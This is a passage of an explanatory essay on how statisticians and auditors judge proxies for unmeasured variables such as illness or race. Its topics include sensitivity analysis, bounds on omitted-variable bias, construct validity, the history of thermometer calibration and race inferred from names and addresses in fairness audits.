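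The asthma case is good evidence that explaining models is useful, because people had to see what the model did with asthma before they could object to it. But the explanation supplied only part of the diagnosis. The part about intensive care came from knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients, and the 46 features could not have confirmed it. Caruana and colleagues say that their models are not causal and that experts have to work out the reasons behind the patterns.

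The rule also drew attention because it was so implausible. If intensive care had only made asthma look somewhat less dangerous than it is, the explanation would have been just as accurate about the model, and doctors might well have accepted it.

### Proxies for group membership

Auditors who look for discrimination often want to know about the model itself. A lender that is barred from using race can leave it out of the data, but an applicant's zip code may carry much of the same information. Zip code is then a proxy for group membership, which the model does not receive but the auditor often knows or can estimate.

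Tschantz separates proxy capacity (how accurately a feature can reveal the group) from proxy use (whether the model relies on the feature). "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim about capacity, while "The credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a claim about use. The influence check can show whether the model relies on zip code at all. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to European Union law, under which a decision based on pregnancy counts as direct discrimination on grounds of sex. Weerts and colleagues point out that photographs of faces can reveal skin colour, but that a system trained on them does not necessarily use it.

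Capacity and use together are not enough for what most people mean by proxy discrimination. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The result is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia would rely on it heavily, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when it bears directly on the disease.

Some legal scholars therefore add a condition about why the feature predicts the outcome. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a car insurer's model uses part-time work because women, who make fewer claims, more often work part-time, and this would be proxy discrimination. A hiring model that used vocabulary as a sign of education would not meet the condition if vocabulary was associated with religion only because education affects both. Every test on the models' inputs could give the same result for both, because the difference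 lies outside the models, in why each feature predicts the outcome. Tschantz reviews many such definitions, including one based on how a coefficient shifts when the protected attribute is added to the model, and concludes that none is clearly the right one.

An explanation can be accurate, leave out the protected attribute and still apply to only one group. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define an explanation as a minimal set of a person's features that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other features are. In their example, a model classes a man named Yahya as a good credit risk. His explanation consists of his age, savings, length of last credit, reason for borrowing and marital status. It does not include gender, so changing his gender alone would not change the decision. But Yahya is single and borrowing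 to buy a car, and the German credit data they use contain no women who are both, so in the data, his explanation fits only men.

Sonna and Grastien also prove a result that is uncomfortable for the influence check. Whenever the known constraints on real people allow a proxy for gender, it is possible to build two decision rules that agree on every real person, although one depends on gender under the usual definition and the other does not. As with the duplicate columns, the check depends on how a model treats people who do not exist. (In practice the constraints come from a dataset, and single women do borrow money to buy cars.)

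Deciding whether Yahya's treatment was fair takes more than this. Sonna and Grastien say that people with equal aptitude should get equal decisions. By aptitude they mean the quality relevant to the decision that the recorded features are supposed to reflect. Aptitude itself is not recorded, so they assume a mapping from aptitude to recorded features for each group. Aptitude is a missing variable, as illness is at the clinic, and the assumed mapping corresponds to an assumption about how many visits equally ill people make in each group.

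Another test measures capacity alone. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes treating a feature as a proxy if, in some range of its values, members of a group make up at least a share T of the people. This catches features that reveal the group only in a small range, which a correlation can miss. The threshold depends on the group's share π of the whole population:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ).

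B, the required strength of evidence, is how many times more common values in that range must be among group members than among everyone else. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a ratio of 19 for a group that is half the population, but about 614 for a group that is 3% of it. If B is 19 for both, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller one. Lenders often have to estimate group membership from surnames and addresses. This pulls the measured shares towards the population average, so Sharma recommends lowering the threshold further in that case.

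Clinic visits would easily count as a proxy for group A. If the two groups are equal in size, about 8% of people make more than 7 visits, and over 99% of them are in group A. This follows from the distribution of visits, so it holds whether group A is sicker or merely lives closer to the clinic. A regulator might accept the use of visits in the first case but object in the second.

Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, leaves that kind of decision to the people applying the test. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, but reviewers have agreed that lenders may use them. Sharma suggests using such accepted features as reference points when choosing the threshold, B. B then depends partly on an earlier judgement about what credit scores legitimately measure.

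### Accuracy for each group, and the gap itself

Many explanations of complex models are approximations, and these can be more accurate for one group than for another. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied this with LIME in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. LIME explains a single prediction by altering the person's features many times, running the model on the altered copies and fitting a simple linear model to the results. The researchers compared how often the linear model agreed with the original model in each group.

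In simulated data, leaving out a variable with a strong effect on the outcome raised the difference in agreement between the groups from 0.09 to 1.55 percentage points for a neural network, but hardly changed it for logistic regression. On real data about the incomes of 48,842 people, leaving out nationality made the difference slightly smaller. These results are weak evidence that a missing variable by itself makes explanations less accurate for one group.

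The effect was much larger in simulations where the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed between the groups. When that difference was large and the neural network had no column for group membership, the groups' rates of agreement differed by almost 28 percentage points. An analyst whose data show such a difference should therefore check an approximate explanation separately in each group. This requires no new measurements, because the check compares the explanation with the model. Changing an input and rerunning the model avoids the problem because it involves no approximation.

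A perfectly accurate explanation of a model may still not explain the group gap, because the gap is a fact about two populations and the analyst can fit more than one model to them. The clinic's 80% comes from a model that includes group membership. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the analyst removes group membership from the model, as a lender might have to. The best single line through everyone's data then has a slope of 2.25 points per visit, because the slope now also includes some of the difference between the groups. The 2 extra visits in group A therefore account for 2.25 × 2 = 4.5 of the 5 points, or 90%.

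Both percentages correctly describe their models, and changing the inputs would confirm this. The models predict almost equally well, with an error variance of 3 for the first and 3.125 for the second. Naming the model along with the percentage, as a defender of model explanations might suggest, would make the analyst's statement accurate, but someone who asked why the groups differ would still have two answers and no reason to prefer either.

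## The case that assumptions and bounds can replace a measurement

An analyst who cannot measure illness can still calculate how much of the difference between the groups it would explain, under a stated assumption about how badly visits record it. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. The case for it is that readers often don't need an exact figure, only good reason to think that no believable flaw in the proxy would overturn the finding.

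At the clinic, the flaws come down to two numbers: the reliability of visits, r, and group B's shortfall in visits at equal illness, d. Illness explains

(2 ÷ r) × (2 − d)

of the 5 points between the groups. Dividing by r corrects for noise, and subtracting d corrects for the shift. The formula assumes that visits do not themselves affect scores, and that r and the number of points per unit of illness are the same in both groups. It gives these results, in points:

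| Shortfall d | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 visits | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value above 5 means that illness more than accounts for the gap, so group B would score higher among equally ill people. If the shortfall is 2 visits, illness explains none of the gap, whatever the reliability. For illness to explain less than half the gap, the shortfall has to exceed 0.75 visits if r is 1, one visit if r is 0.8 and 1.25 visits if r is 0.6, so noise makes the finding somewhat harder to overturn. The two errors can also cancel. If r is 0.8 and d is 0.4, illness explains exactly 4 points, and the analyst's 80% is correct by chance.

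If she can't defend single values, she can give ranges. Suppose she argues that r lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and that the shortfall is at most half a visit. Illness then explains between 3.3 and 5.7 points, or at least two-thirds of the gap. A critic who thinks that illness explains nothing has to argue that people in group B miss 2 of every 6 visits that equally ill people in group A make. A doctor who works there may well have an opinion about that without having seen the dataset.

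### Impact times imbalance

The clinic formula is a special case of omitted-variable bias, the error from leaving out of a regression a variable related both to the outcome and to something the regression includes. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises this bias as the missing variable's impact times its imbalance. Impact is the difference in the outcome associated with one more unit of the missing variable, among people alike on everything in the regression. Imbalance is the difference in the missing variable between the two groups, among people alike on the other recorded features.

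With r = 0.8, the impact of illness is 2.5 points per unit. Among people with equal visits, group A is 0.4 − d units more ill than group B. Visits explain 4 points, so illness explains 4 + 2.5 × (0.4 − d). A shortfall of one visit (d = 1) gives 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points, as in the table.

Impact and imbalance are hard to judge when the missing variable has no natural unit, as with political attitudes. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore work with shares of variance. Their term for the variable whose coefficient is in doubt is the treatment. Let p be the share of the outcome's remaining variance that the missing variable explains, after the regression has used everything on record, and let q be the same share for the treatment. Then

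bias ÷ estimate = √(p × q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ f,

where f is the coefficient's t-value, which any regression program prints, divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of people). The robustness value is the level at which p and q, if equal, would make the bias as large as the estimate.

Their example comes from Darfur, in Sudan, where people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher than others on an index of pro-peace attitudes that runs from 0 to 1. The robustness value is 13.9%, which means that a missing variable that explained less than that share of the remaining variance in both attitudes and injury could not reduce the estimate to zero. Explaining 7.6% of both would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

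Whether 13.9% is a lot depends on which variables might be missing. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits*, introduced the term benchmarking for judging the strength of a missing variable by comparing it with recorded ones. In Darfur, a militia singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the best predictor of who was harmed within a village. A missing variable as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% of the remaining variance in injury. It would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size, and a variable three times as strong would reduce it to 32%.

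Cinelli and Hazlett show by simulation that reading a benchmark's strength directly from the regression can mislead. They simulated a treatment with no effect and a missing variable that behaved exactly like a recorded one. When the regression left out the missing variable, the estimated effect was 0.5. By the informal benchmark, a missing variable of this strength would lower the estimate only to 0.31, but including it would lower the estimate to 0. The benchmark is wrong because leaving out a variable distorts the apparent strength of those that remain, which Cinelli and Hazlett's own bounds correct for.

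Cinelli and Hazlett looked at 64 papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis. Their method of sensitivity analysis has since spread widely in the social sciences, according to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026).

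For proxies, however, a high robustness value can mislead. If the clinic's two groups are equal in size, a missing variable would need to explain 55% of the remaining variance in both scores and group membership to remove the 4 points. Few recorded features would come close, but a shortfall of 2 visits is enough. With r = 0.8, it means that illness explains a third of the remaining variance in scores and two-thirds of that in group membership, which has the same effect as 55% of each. Average illness is then 6 in both groups, so illness has no overall connection with group. The strong connection appears only among people with equal visits, because a person in group B has to be much more ill to have made as many. An analyst who asked how much illness could plausibly differ between the groups overall would miss this connection.

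### Bounds for the explained part

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022) adapted the approach to group gaps. It compared the cardiovascular health of Black women and White men in a US study of midlife. After adjustment for age and genetic vulnerability, Black women's health was worse by 0.965 on the paper's measure. The paper estimates that this gap would shrink by 0.360, or 37.3%, if Black women had the same levels of education as White men.

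That estimate assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both education and health, but discrimination might affect both. In Park and colleagues' linear model, the resulting bias is the product of three numbers: the group difference in education, the change in discrimination that goes with one more unit of education, and the difference in health that goes with discrimination. The first is 1.736 units in the data. For the third, they assumed 0.993, the difference that one unit of education makes to health for White men. For the bias to account for the whole 0.360, the chance of having experienced discrimination would then have to differ by 20.8 percentage points between people one unit apart in education but otherwise alike (1.736 × 0.208 × 0.993 ≈ 0.36). They thought a difference that large was unlikely.

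The arithmetic is sound, but "unlikely" is their judgement, and another of their results gives some reason for caution. When they left out childhood abuse and childhood socioeconomic status, the reduction was 50.2% instead of 37.3%. Those two recorded variables changed the result by 13 percentage points, and an unrecorded third might change it further. The example also assumes that education is recorded correctly. The worry there is a variable that affects both education and health, whereas the worry at the clinic is what the feature itself records.

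Other researchers have extended these tools to more flexible models. *Long Story Short* (2022), by Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, derives bounds on omitted-variable bias that do not require a linear model. The bounds cover the effect of changing the distribution of a feature, which is close to what the explained part measures. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) benchmarks a missing variable against whether a person expected to earn a bachelor's degree, and shows the results for a variable one, two and three times as strong as that expectation.

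The choice of benchmark still matters a good deal. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses Shapley values to divide the bias of an unadjusted comparison among the recorded variables. An analyst could use it to find the recorded variable that distorts the comparison most and make that variable the benchmark. But the method treats the bias as zero once every recorded variable is in the regression, so it cannot estimate how much bias an unrecorded variable adds.

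### Every model that predicts nearly as well

The bounds so far start from a single fitted model, but other models may predict equally well while using the features differently, which is called the Rashomon effect. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) presents UNIVERSE, a method that handles both this effect and missing variables. It bounds the importance a feature would have in the best possible model if no variables were missing.

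A small example, adapted from their appendix, shows how it works. Two recorded features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For half the people, the outcome equals the first feature. For the other half, the outcome is 1 when the two features differ and 0 when they match. The missing variable is which half each person belongs to.

Each half has a rule that predicts perfectly for its own members. Either rule is right for 75% of the whole population, because it is right only half the time in the other half. The analyst doesn't know either rule, but if she collects every model with an error rate of 25% or less, her collection must include both. That 25% is the loss allowance, a ceiling on how badly any of these hidden rules would predict for the whole population. An analyst who sets a low ceiling believes that the dataset already contains most of what matters.

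She then measures how important the first feature is to each model in the collection. One way is to replace each person's value for that feature with the value of someone chosen at random and measure how much the error rate rises. The smallest and largest rises are the bounds. In this example, the error rate rises by 25 percentage points for all four qualifying models, so both bounds are 25.

The true figure is 50. Someone who knew which half each person was in would predict perfectly, and scrambling the first feature would make half of those predictions wrong. The bounds miss this because scrambling the feature lowers each rule's accuracy by 50 points in the rule's own half but doesn't change it in the other half. UNIVERSE therefore has a second allowance, for what Donnelly and colleagues call drift, the difference between a feature's importance to a rule among the people the rule fits and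 among everyone else. Here the drift is 50 points, and widening the bounds by that much in each direction gives a range from −25 to 75, which contains the true figure but also zero.

With real samples, the analyst must also add margins for chance, both when deciding which models qualify and when measuring importance. Donnelly and colleagues prove that the resulting interval contains the true importance with at least the chosen probability, as long as the two allowances are large enough and the hidden rules belong to the type of model the analyst considers.

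They illustrate the problem with data from the credit-scoring company FICO on 10,459 people, using models that predict who will repay a line of credit within two years. When the models could use only one feature, the percentage of a person's credit accounts that carry a balance, that feature looked clearly important, and its interval excluded zero. As they added other features, the interval came to include zero. An analyst with only the first feature would have had no warning of this. Another feature, a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies, stayed important even when the models used every recorded feature.

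Donnelly and colleagues then used UNIVERSE to ask whether models would still depend on the risk score if the dataset also recorded something like income. Their best model had an error rate of 29%. Even with no allowance for drift, raising the loss allowance to 32% let in a model that did not depend on the score. This means the data cannot rule out a replacement for the score once the analyst allows 3 percentage points more error, but nobody has yet found one. That is a weaker result than their conclusion that other, easier-to-interpret features could easily replace the score.

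To check the guarantee, they needed data with a known true importance. They took four real datasets, on criminal reoffending, student dropout, credit and wine, and split each in two. They fitted a small decision tree to each half, barred the second tree from using the first one's features, and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. They then hid which half each record came from. In all four datasets, the full method's intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target, based on 100 random draws at each of several sample sizes. Intervals without all the adjustments could fall well short of that target, notably on the reoffending data.

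This is good evidence that the mathematics works on realistic features. But the tests used the true values of both allowances, which a real analyst would not have, so they provide no evidence that analysts can choose them well.

UNIVERSE also answers a slightly different question from the clinic's. It bounds how much visits would matter in a model that included illness as well. If visits are a noisy count of illness, their importance would be zero, because the model would use illness instead. Illness might still explain the whole gap. So an interval that includes zero counts against the claim that visits matter in themselves, but not against the claim that visits stand for illness and illness matters.

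### A second proxy

An analyst can work out the reliability of visits without medically examining anyone if the dataset holds another record of illness. Suppose she also has each person's number of prescriptions, that one more unit of illness brings one more prescription on average, and that the errors in the two counts are unrelated. Under these assumptions, visits and prescriptions vary together within a group only because of illness, so their covariance equals the variance of illness. If the covariance is 0.8 and the variance of visits is 1, then r is 0.8.

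She can check the assumption of equal scaling if the errors are also unrelated to the scores. If a unit of illness led to only half a prescription, prescriptions would have half the covariance with scores that visits have, 1 instead of 2, and she could correct for it. The assumption that the errors in visits and prescriptions are unrelated to each other is less secure. People who worry about their health may both see the doctor more and get more prescriptions. If the true reliability were 0.6 and this worry added 0.2 to the covariance between visits and prescriptions, she would still calculate 0.8.

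The shift is much harder to learn about. Let e be group B's shortfall in prescriptions at equal illness, just as d is its shortfall in visits. The difference between the groups in average visits is the difference in illness plus d, and the difference in average prescriptions is the difference in illness plus e. Subtracting one from the other gives d − e, which is all we can learn about d and e from the data. If group A averages 2 more visits and 2 more prescriptions, then d and e are equal. Both could be 0, in which case illness explains all 5 points, or both could be 2, in which case it explains none. The second case is plausible because people who cannot get to a doctor don't get prescriptions either.

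In much more general settings, statisticians have studied when proxies are enough. In *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, Kuroki and Pearl (2014) derived conditions under which an analyst can use proxies of a missing variable to recover a causal effect, in some cases without any outside study. With two proxies, their approach first works out how a proxy is related to the missing variable. In *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) showed that this step is unnecessary. The effect can be identified, meaning that only one value fits the data and the assumptions, even when the proxy's relationship to the missing variable cannot be.

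When everything is normally distributed, their method needs only two regressions. The analyst first regresses scores on visits and group, which gives 2 points per visit and a group difference of 1 point. She then regresses prescriptions on visits and group. Call the coefficient on visits g and the group difference h. The difference in scores between equally ill people in the two groups is

1 − 2 × h ÷ g.

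Suppose prescriptions have no shift and r is 0.8, so g is 0.8. If visits have no shift either, h is 0.4 and the formula gives 0, so illness explains the whole gap. If group B falls 2 visits short, h is −1.6 and the formula gives 5, so illness explains nothing. Both answers are correct, although the visit and score data are the same in both cases.

The method requires prescriptions to be independent of group and visits given illness, and visits to be independent of scores given illness and group. At the same level of illness, visits may therefore differ between the groups, but prescriptions may not, so prescriptions must satisfy measurement invariance. If prescriptions also fall 2 short in group B, h goes back to 0.4, the formula gives 0, and the analyst attributes the whole gap to illness when illness explains none of it.

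Miao and colleagues point out that the data can also confirm the requirement that both proxies carry enough information about the missing variable. With two-category variables, the proxies only need to be correlated within each group. But two proxies with the same shift pass this check as easily as two with no shift. A falsification test can sometimes detect a violation of independence, but passing one doesn't prove that independence holds.

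A suitable second proxy is easier to find in some settings than in others. For studies of many possible causes at once, *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) says it is plausible that the right variables could often be collected without much difficulty. Comparing social groups is harder because distance, cost and mistrust of doctors can affect visits, prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays together, so several columns from the same health service may contain the same shift. A blood test given to everyone at work or school would be a better second proxy than another count of visits or prescriptions.

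A second proxy can also help when the analyst only wants to know whether there is any effect. *Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) tested this on simulated data in which one proxy influenced the outcome. A test using only that proxy kept false alarms under control but often missed real effects, and adding a second proxy made those effects detectable. This result again depends on the second proxy meeting its conditions, which the simulation guaranteed.

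### Unmeasured, but open to dispute

An advocate of measurement will object that all these methods replace one unmeasured quantity with another. Nobody has measured the shortfall d, the loss allowance, the strength of a missing variable relative to gender, or the independence of two sets of errors. Donnelly and colleagues leave the analyst to choose a reasonable loss allowance. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes the literature on sensitivity analysis as a conundrum because decision-makers value information about robustness but usually can't use it without directly judging how large the biases could plausibly be.

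Benchmarks don't remove the difficulty. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes the standard warning that bias from recorded variables need not indicate bias from unrecorded ones. There are also many ways to define the relative importance of recorded and unrecorded variables, and according to *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) each leads to a different check. An analyst could try several and report the most flattering. Even with an agreed definition, someone has to decide how much robustness is enough. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) acknowledges that its conclusion about one set of outcomes depends heavily on a subjective cutoff.

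Cinelli and Hazlett accept much of this. They refuse to name a robustness value that would count as safe in every study, and they warn that a weak benchmark makes a finding look sturdier than it is. But they argue that the calculation raises the standard for both sides. A critic can't dismiss a finding just by naming a variable that might be missing, because that variable may be too weak to account for the result. A researcher who reports a finding has to explain why a missing variable strong enough to account for it is unlikely.

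A further, stronger reply to the objection is that an analyst who skips the sensitivity analysis still makes assumptions. Anyone who reads the 80% as a figure for illness has implicitly chosen a cell of the clinic's table, usually the one with r = 1 and d = 0.

Someone who reads the 80% as a figure for illness implicitly chooses a cell of the table, usually the one with r = 1 and d = 0.

How well assumptions and bounds can replace a measurement depends on the claim. "Illness explains at least half the gap, provided that group B's shortfall is no more than 0.75 visits" holds for every possible reliability, because lower reliability only raises the share explained. The analyst can publish that claim without measuring anyone's illness, and a reader who knows the area can judge whether the condition is believable. But if nobody can say whether the shortfall is nearer to 0 or to 2 visits, illness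 could explain anywhere from none of the gap to all of it, and no choice of method will narrow that range.

A little outside data would then help more than further calculation. If visits have a reliability of 0.8, examining 50 people from each group would determine the shortfall to within about 0.2 of a visit, provided the examinations record illness equally well in both.

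## The case that an external measurement is only another proxy

The examinations must record illness equally well in both groups, but they could fail this condition just as visits could. If people in group B describe their symptoms less fully than equally ill people in group A, a doctor who relies on what patients say will underrate group B's illness, and the measurement will also have a shift between the groups.

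In the shifted count, average illness is 6 in both groups, so illness explains none of the gap. If a doctor rates group B 1 unit too low, he will record averages of 6 and 5, and the analyst will conclude that illness explains 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 points. That is closer to the correct answer of 0 than the 4 points she got from visits, but it is still wrong. If he rates group B 2 units too low, he will record 6 and 4, and she will think he has confirmed her estimate of 80%.

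An external measurement can also make a correct answer wrong. When the count is exact, average illness is 4 in group B and 6 in the other group, and the analyst's answer of 4 points is correct. If a doctor rates group B 1 unit too high, the recorded averages will be 5 and 6, and the analyst will change the answer to 2 points.

If visits have no noise, a shift of d in visits makes the estimate wrong by 2 × d points, and a shift of k in the doctor's ratings makes it wrong by 2 × k. The doctor's ratings therefore improve the estimate only if k is smaller than d in absolute value. Examining more patients would average out the doctor's random errors but would not remove the shift. To learn k, the analyst would need a better measurement of illness, which could have an unknown shift of its own.

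### Tests and their criteria

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to validate their tests, usually by correlating a test with a criterion, an outside standard such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that the criterion is sometimes no better than the test. They imagine a psychologist who takes counting the dots in a figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks this against psychiatrists' ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, and only habit makes one the test and the other the standard. They warn that checking every criterion against a more ultimate one would lead to "infinite frustration".

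Cronbach and Meehl's alternative is construct validation. An unobservable construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from what they call a nomological network, a system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observable things. A test gains support as a measure of the construct when predictions from the network come true.

For example, suppose a test has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. It might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. The anxiety interpretation predicts this pattern and the ambition interpretation doesn't. (Psychologists later developed formal tests of whether a measure is unrelated to what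 it should be unrelated to.)

The clinic's doctor could defend his ratings in the same way. If they measure illness, they should predict days off work, fall after successful treatment, and not depend on whether he speaks the patient's first language. But when a prediction fails, the correlation alone can't show whether the problem is in the ratings, the other measure or the idea of illness behind both. The defence also works only for people who accept the network. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it isn't. People who disagree about whether chronic tiredness is an illness will have the same problem judging the doctor's ratings.

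The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* quotes a simpler definition from Denny Borsboom, by which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. This definition doesn't depend on a shared theory, but it doesn't help with comparisons between groups. Visits meet it even under the shifted count, because more illness still causes more visits.

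The regress matters much less for some missing variables than for others. In the pneumonia data, the missing variable was whether a patient went to intensive care, and in south London it was which company supplied a house with water. A ward register or a company's customer list might contain errors, but people can correct them without a theory of the construct. Illness, skill and anxiety are harder cases because people can disagree about what would count as a correct record.

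### Thermometers without a standard

Physical measurement once had the same difficulty. Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists learned to measure temperature when they had no independent way of knowing it. NYU's lecture notes on the book describe an experimenter who wants to know the temperature, X, but can see only the height of a liquid in a tube, Y. She needs a rule that turns Y into X, but she can't test the rule without already knowing X.

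The choice of liquid greatly affected the reading. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all show 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water, if their makers have marked them at those two points. But when the mercury thermometer shows 50°C, the alcohol one shows 44°C and the water one 26°C.

Even the boiling point of water took work to establish. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

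De Luc also tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a thermometer filled with mercury, 33.7 on one filled with alcohol and 19.2 on one filled with water. He concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which the chemist John Dalton disputed.

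In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass showed 354°C. Air thermometers did much better: when Regnault varied the density of the air inside them, their readings differed by no more than about 0.3°C.

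As Granados Mateo points out, Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but not that they were correct. If two types of thermometer had each been consistent but had disagreed with each other, his test could not have chosen between them. Agreement between doctors doesn't prove that their ratings are correct either, because two doctors who trained at the same hospital may give every patient the same rating and both underrate group B.

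### Features that are part of the group

Another objection is that some features may not stand for a separate quantity. The clinic analyst treats group membership, illness and visits as three different things. For social groups such as races and sexes, however, a recorded feature may be part of what membership consists of. In chess, moving diagonally is part of what a bishop is, not an effect of being one. Suppose living in a segregated neighbourhood is likewise part of what it is to be Black in an American city. Then there is no hidden quantity behind "neighbourhood" to measure externally, and an analyst who compares Black and White people from the same kind of neighbourhood removes part of the difference she wanted to explain.

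The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, treat race as a collection of elements, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and class. They think this makes research on race easier. A researcher can't assign race at random, but can vary a racial cue, such as the name on a job application, or compare members of one group who differ in a single element.

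In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann are less optimistic that the elements can be separated. Causal diagrams usually assume modularity, meaning that one arrow can change while the rest of the diagram stays the same. A diagram with an arrow from sex to occupation therefore treats sex as a trait that would still be sex if it had no connection with occupation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this a conceptual error. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of sex as a social status, so changing them would change what the category means.

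Naftali Weinberger (2022), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that many experiments on discrimination vary a signal of race, not race itself. If employers reply less often to the same application under a different name, the name made the difference, whatever race is. A critic can also say that facts about a group's social position don't rule out causes in individual lives. Many Black Americans don't live in segregated neighbourhoods, so it makes sense to ask how moving out of one affects a family.

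How much this objection matters for the clinic depends on what the groups are. If A and B are two districts, distance from the clinic is part of living in B, and it would be odd to ask what that distance is a proxy for. But being ill isn't part of living in B, so a doctor still has to measure it. The objection applies only to some features of some groups, so an analyst has to consider each feature separately.

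According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt count race and poverty among the concepts too many-sided for a single scale to capture without losing some of their meaning. Researchers may therefore need several measures, and the right benchmark may depend on their purpose. Self-reported race, for instance, may suit a study of identity better than a study of how employers treat the people they see.

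### Race inferred from names and addresses

Some external measurements are obviously proxies that auditors use for lack of anything better. Except for mortgages, lenders in the United States generally may not record an applicant's race, so auditors often infer it from outside data. One method starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname. It multiplies each race's share by the fraction of that race with the person's first name and the fraction living in the person's area, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Auditors can then label each person with the most probable race.

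*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested how such labels affect an estimated group gap. It used records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. It assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex, based on a driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. The labels were right for 81% of voters overall, but nearly a third of Black voters were labelled White.

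Mislabelling alone makes the gap smaller, because it mixes the groups. Suppose every voter paid the average premium for their self-reported race. The group labelled Black includes 82,036 White voters, who pull its average down to $2.08 above the true White average. The group labelled White includes 140,072 Black voters and some from other minorities, who raise its average by $0.37. The gap between the labelled groups is then $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71, about a third less than the real one. Xin and colleagues also prove that mixing must reduce the variation between groups if equal numbers are mislabelled in each direction. Here the gap shrank even though many more Black voters were labelled White than the reverse, an imbalance that Xin and colleagues describe as comparatively balanced flows.

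With the actual premiums, the gap by label was $3.42, which is 29% too large. This is probably because the method uses people's addresses, so it makes more mistakes in areas where one race predominates, and premiums also vary by area. A White voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labeled "Black" and to face the usual premium there. After adjusting for age, sex and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by label ($2.27) than by self-reported race ($1.74).

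This design probably exaggerates the second effect, because the premiums differ only by area, age and sex, and area is also an input to the labels. Real bills depend on other things too, like driving records, which might weaken the connection. Still, an auditor with only the labels could not have told whether the gap was too small or too large.

Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, reports a much larger distortion in the Adult dataset, a standard set of income records. He treated race as missing for 30,162 people and trained a model to predict it from features such as occupation, family relationship and region of origin. He then used the predicted probabilities in place of race to estimate racial differences in the chance of a high income, adjusting for age, education and sex. Because the dataset records race, he could compare these estimates with those based on recorded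 race.

He compared three racial categories with White people, using three weighted combinations of the gaps. For the combination the proxy was most informative about, the estimate was 0.034 with the proxy and 0.028 with recorded race. For the other two, the estimates were −0.584 and −0.472 with the proxy but −0.079 and −0.065 with recorded race, so the proxy made these differences about seven times too large.

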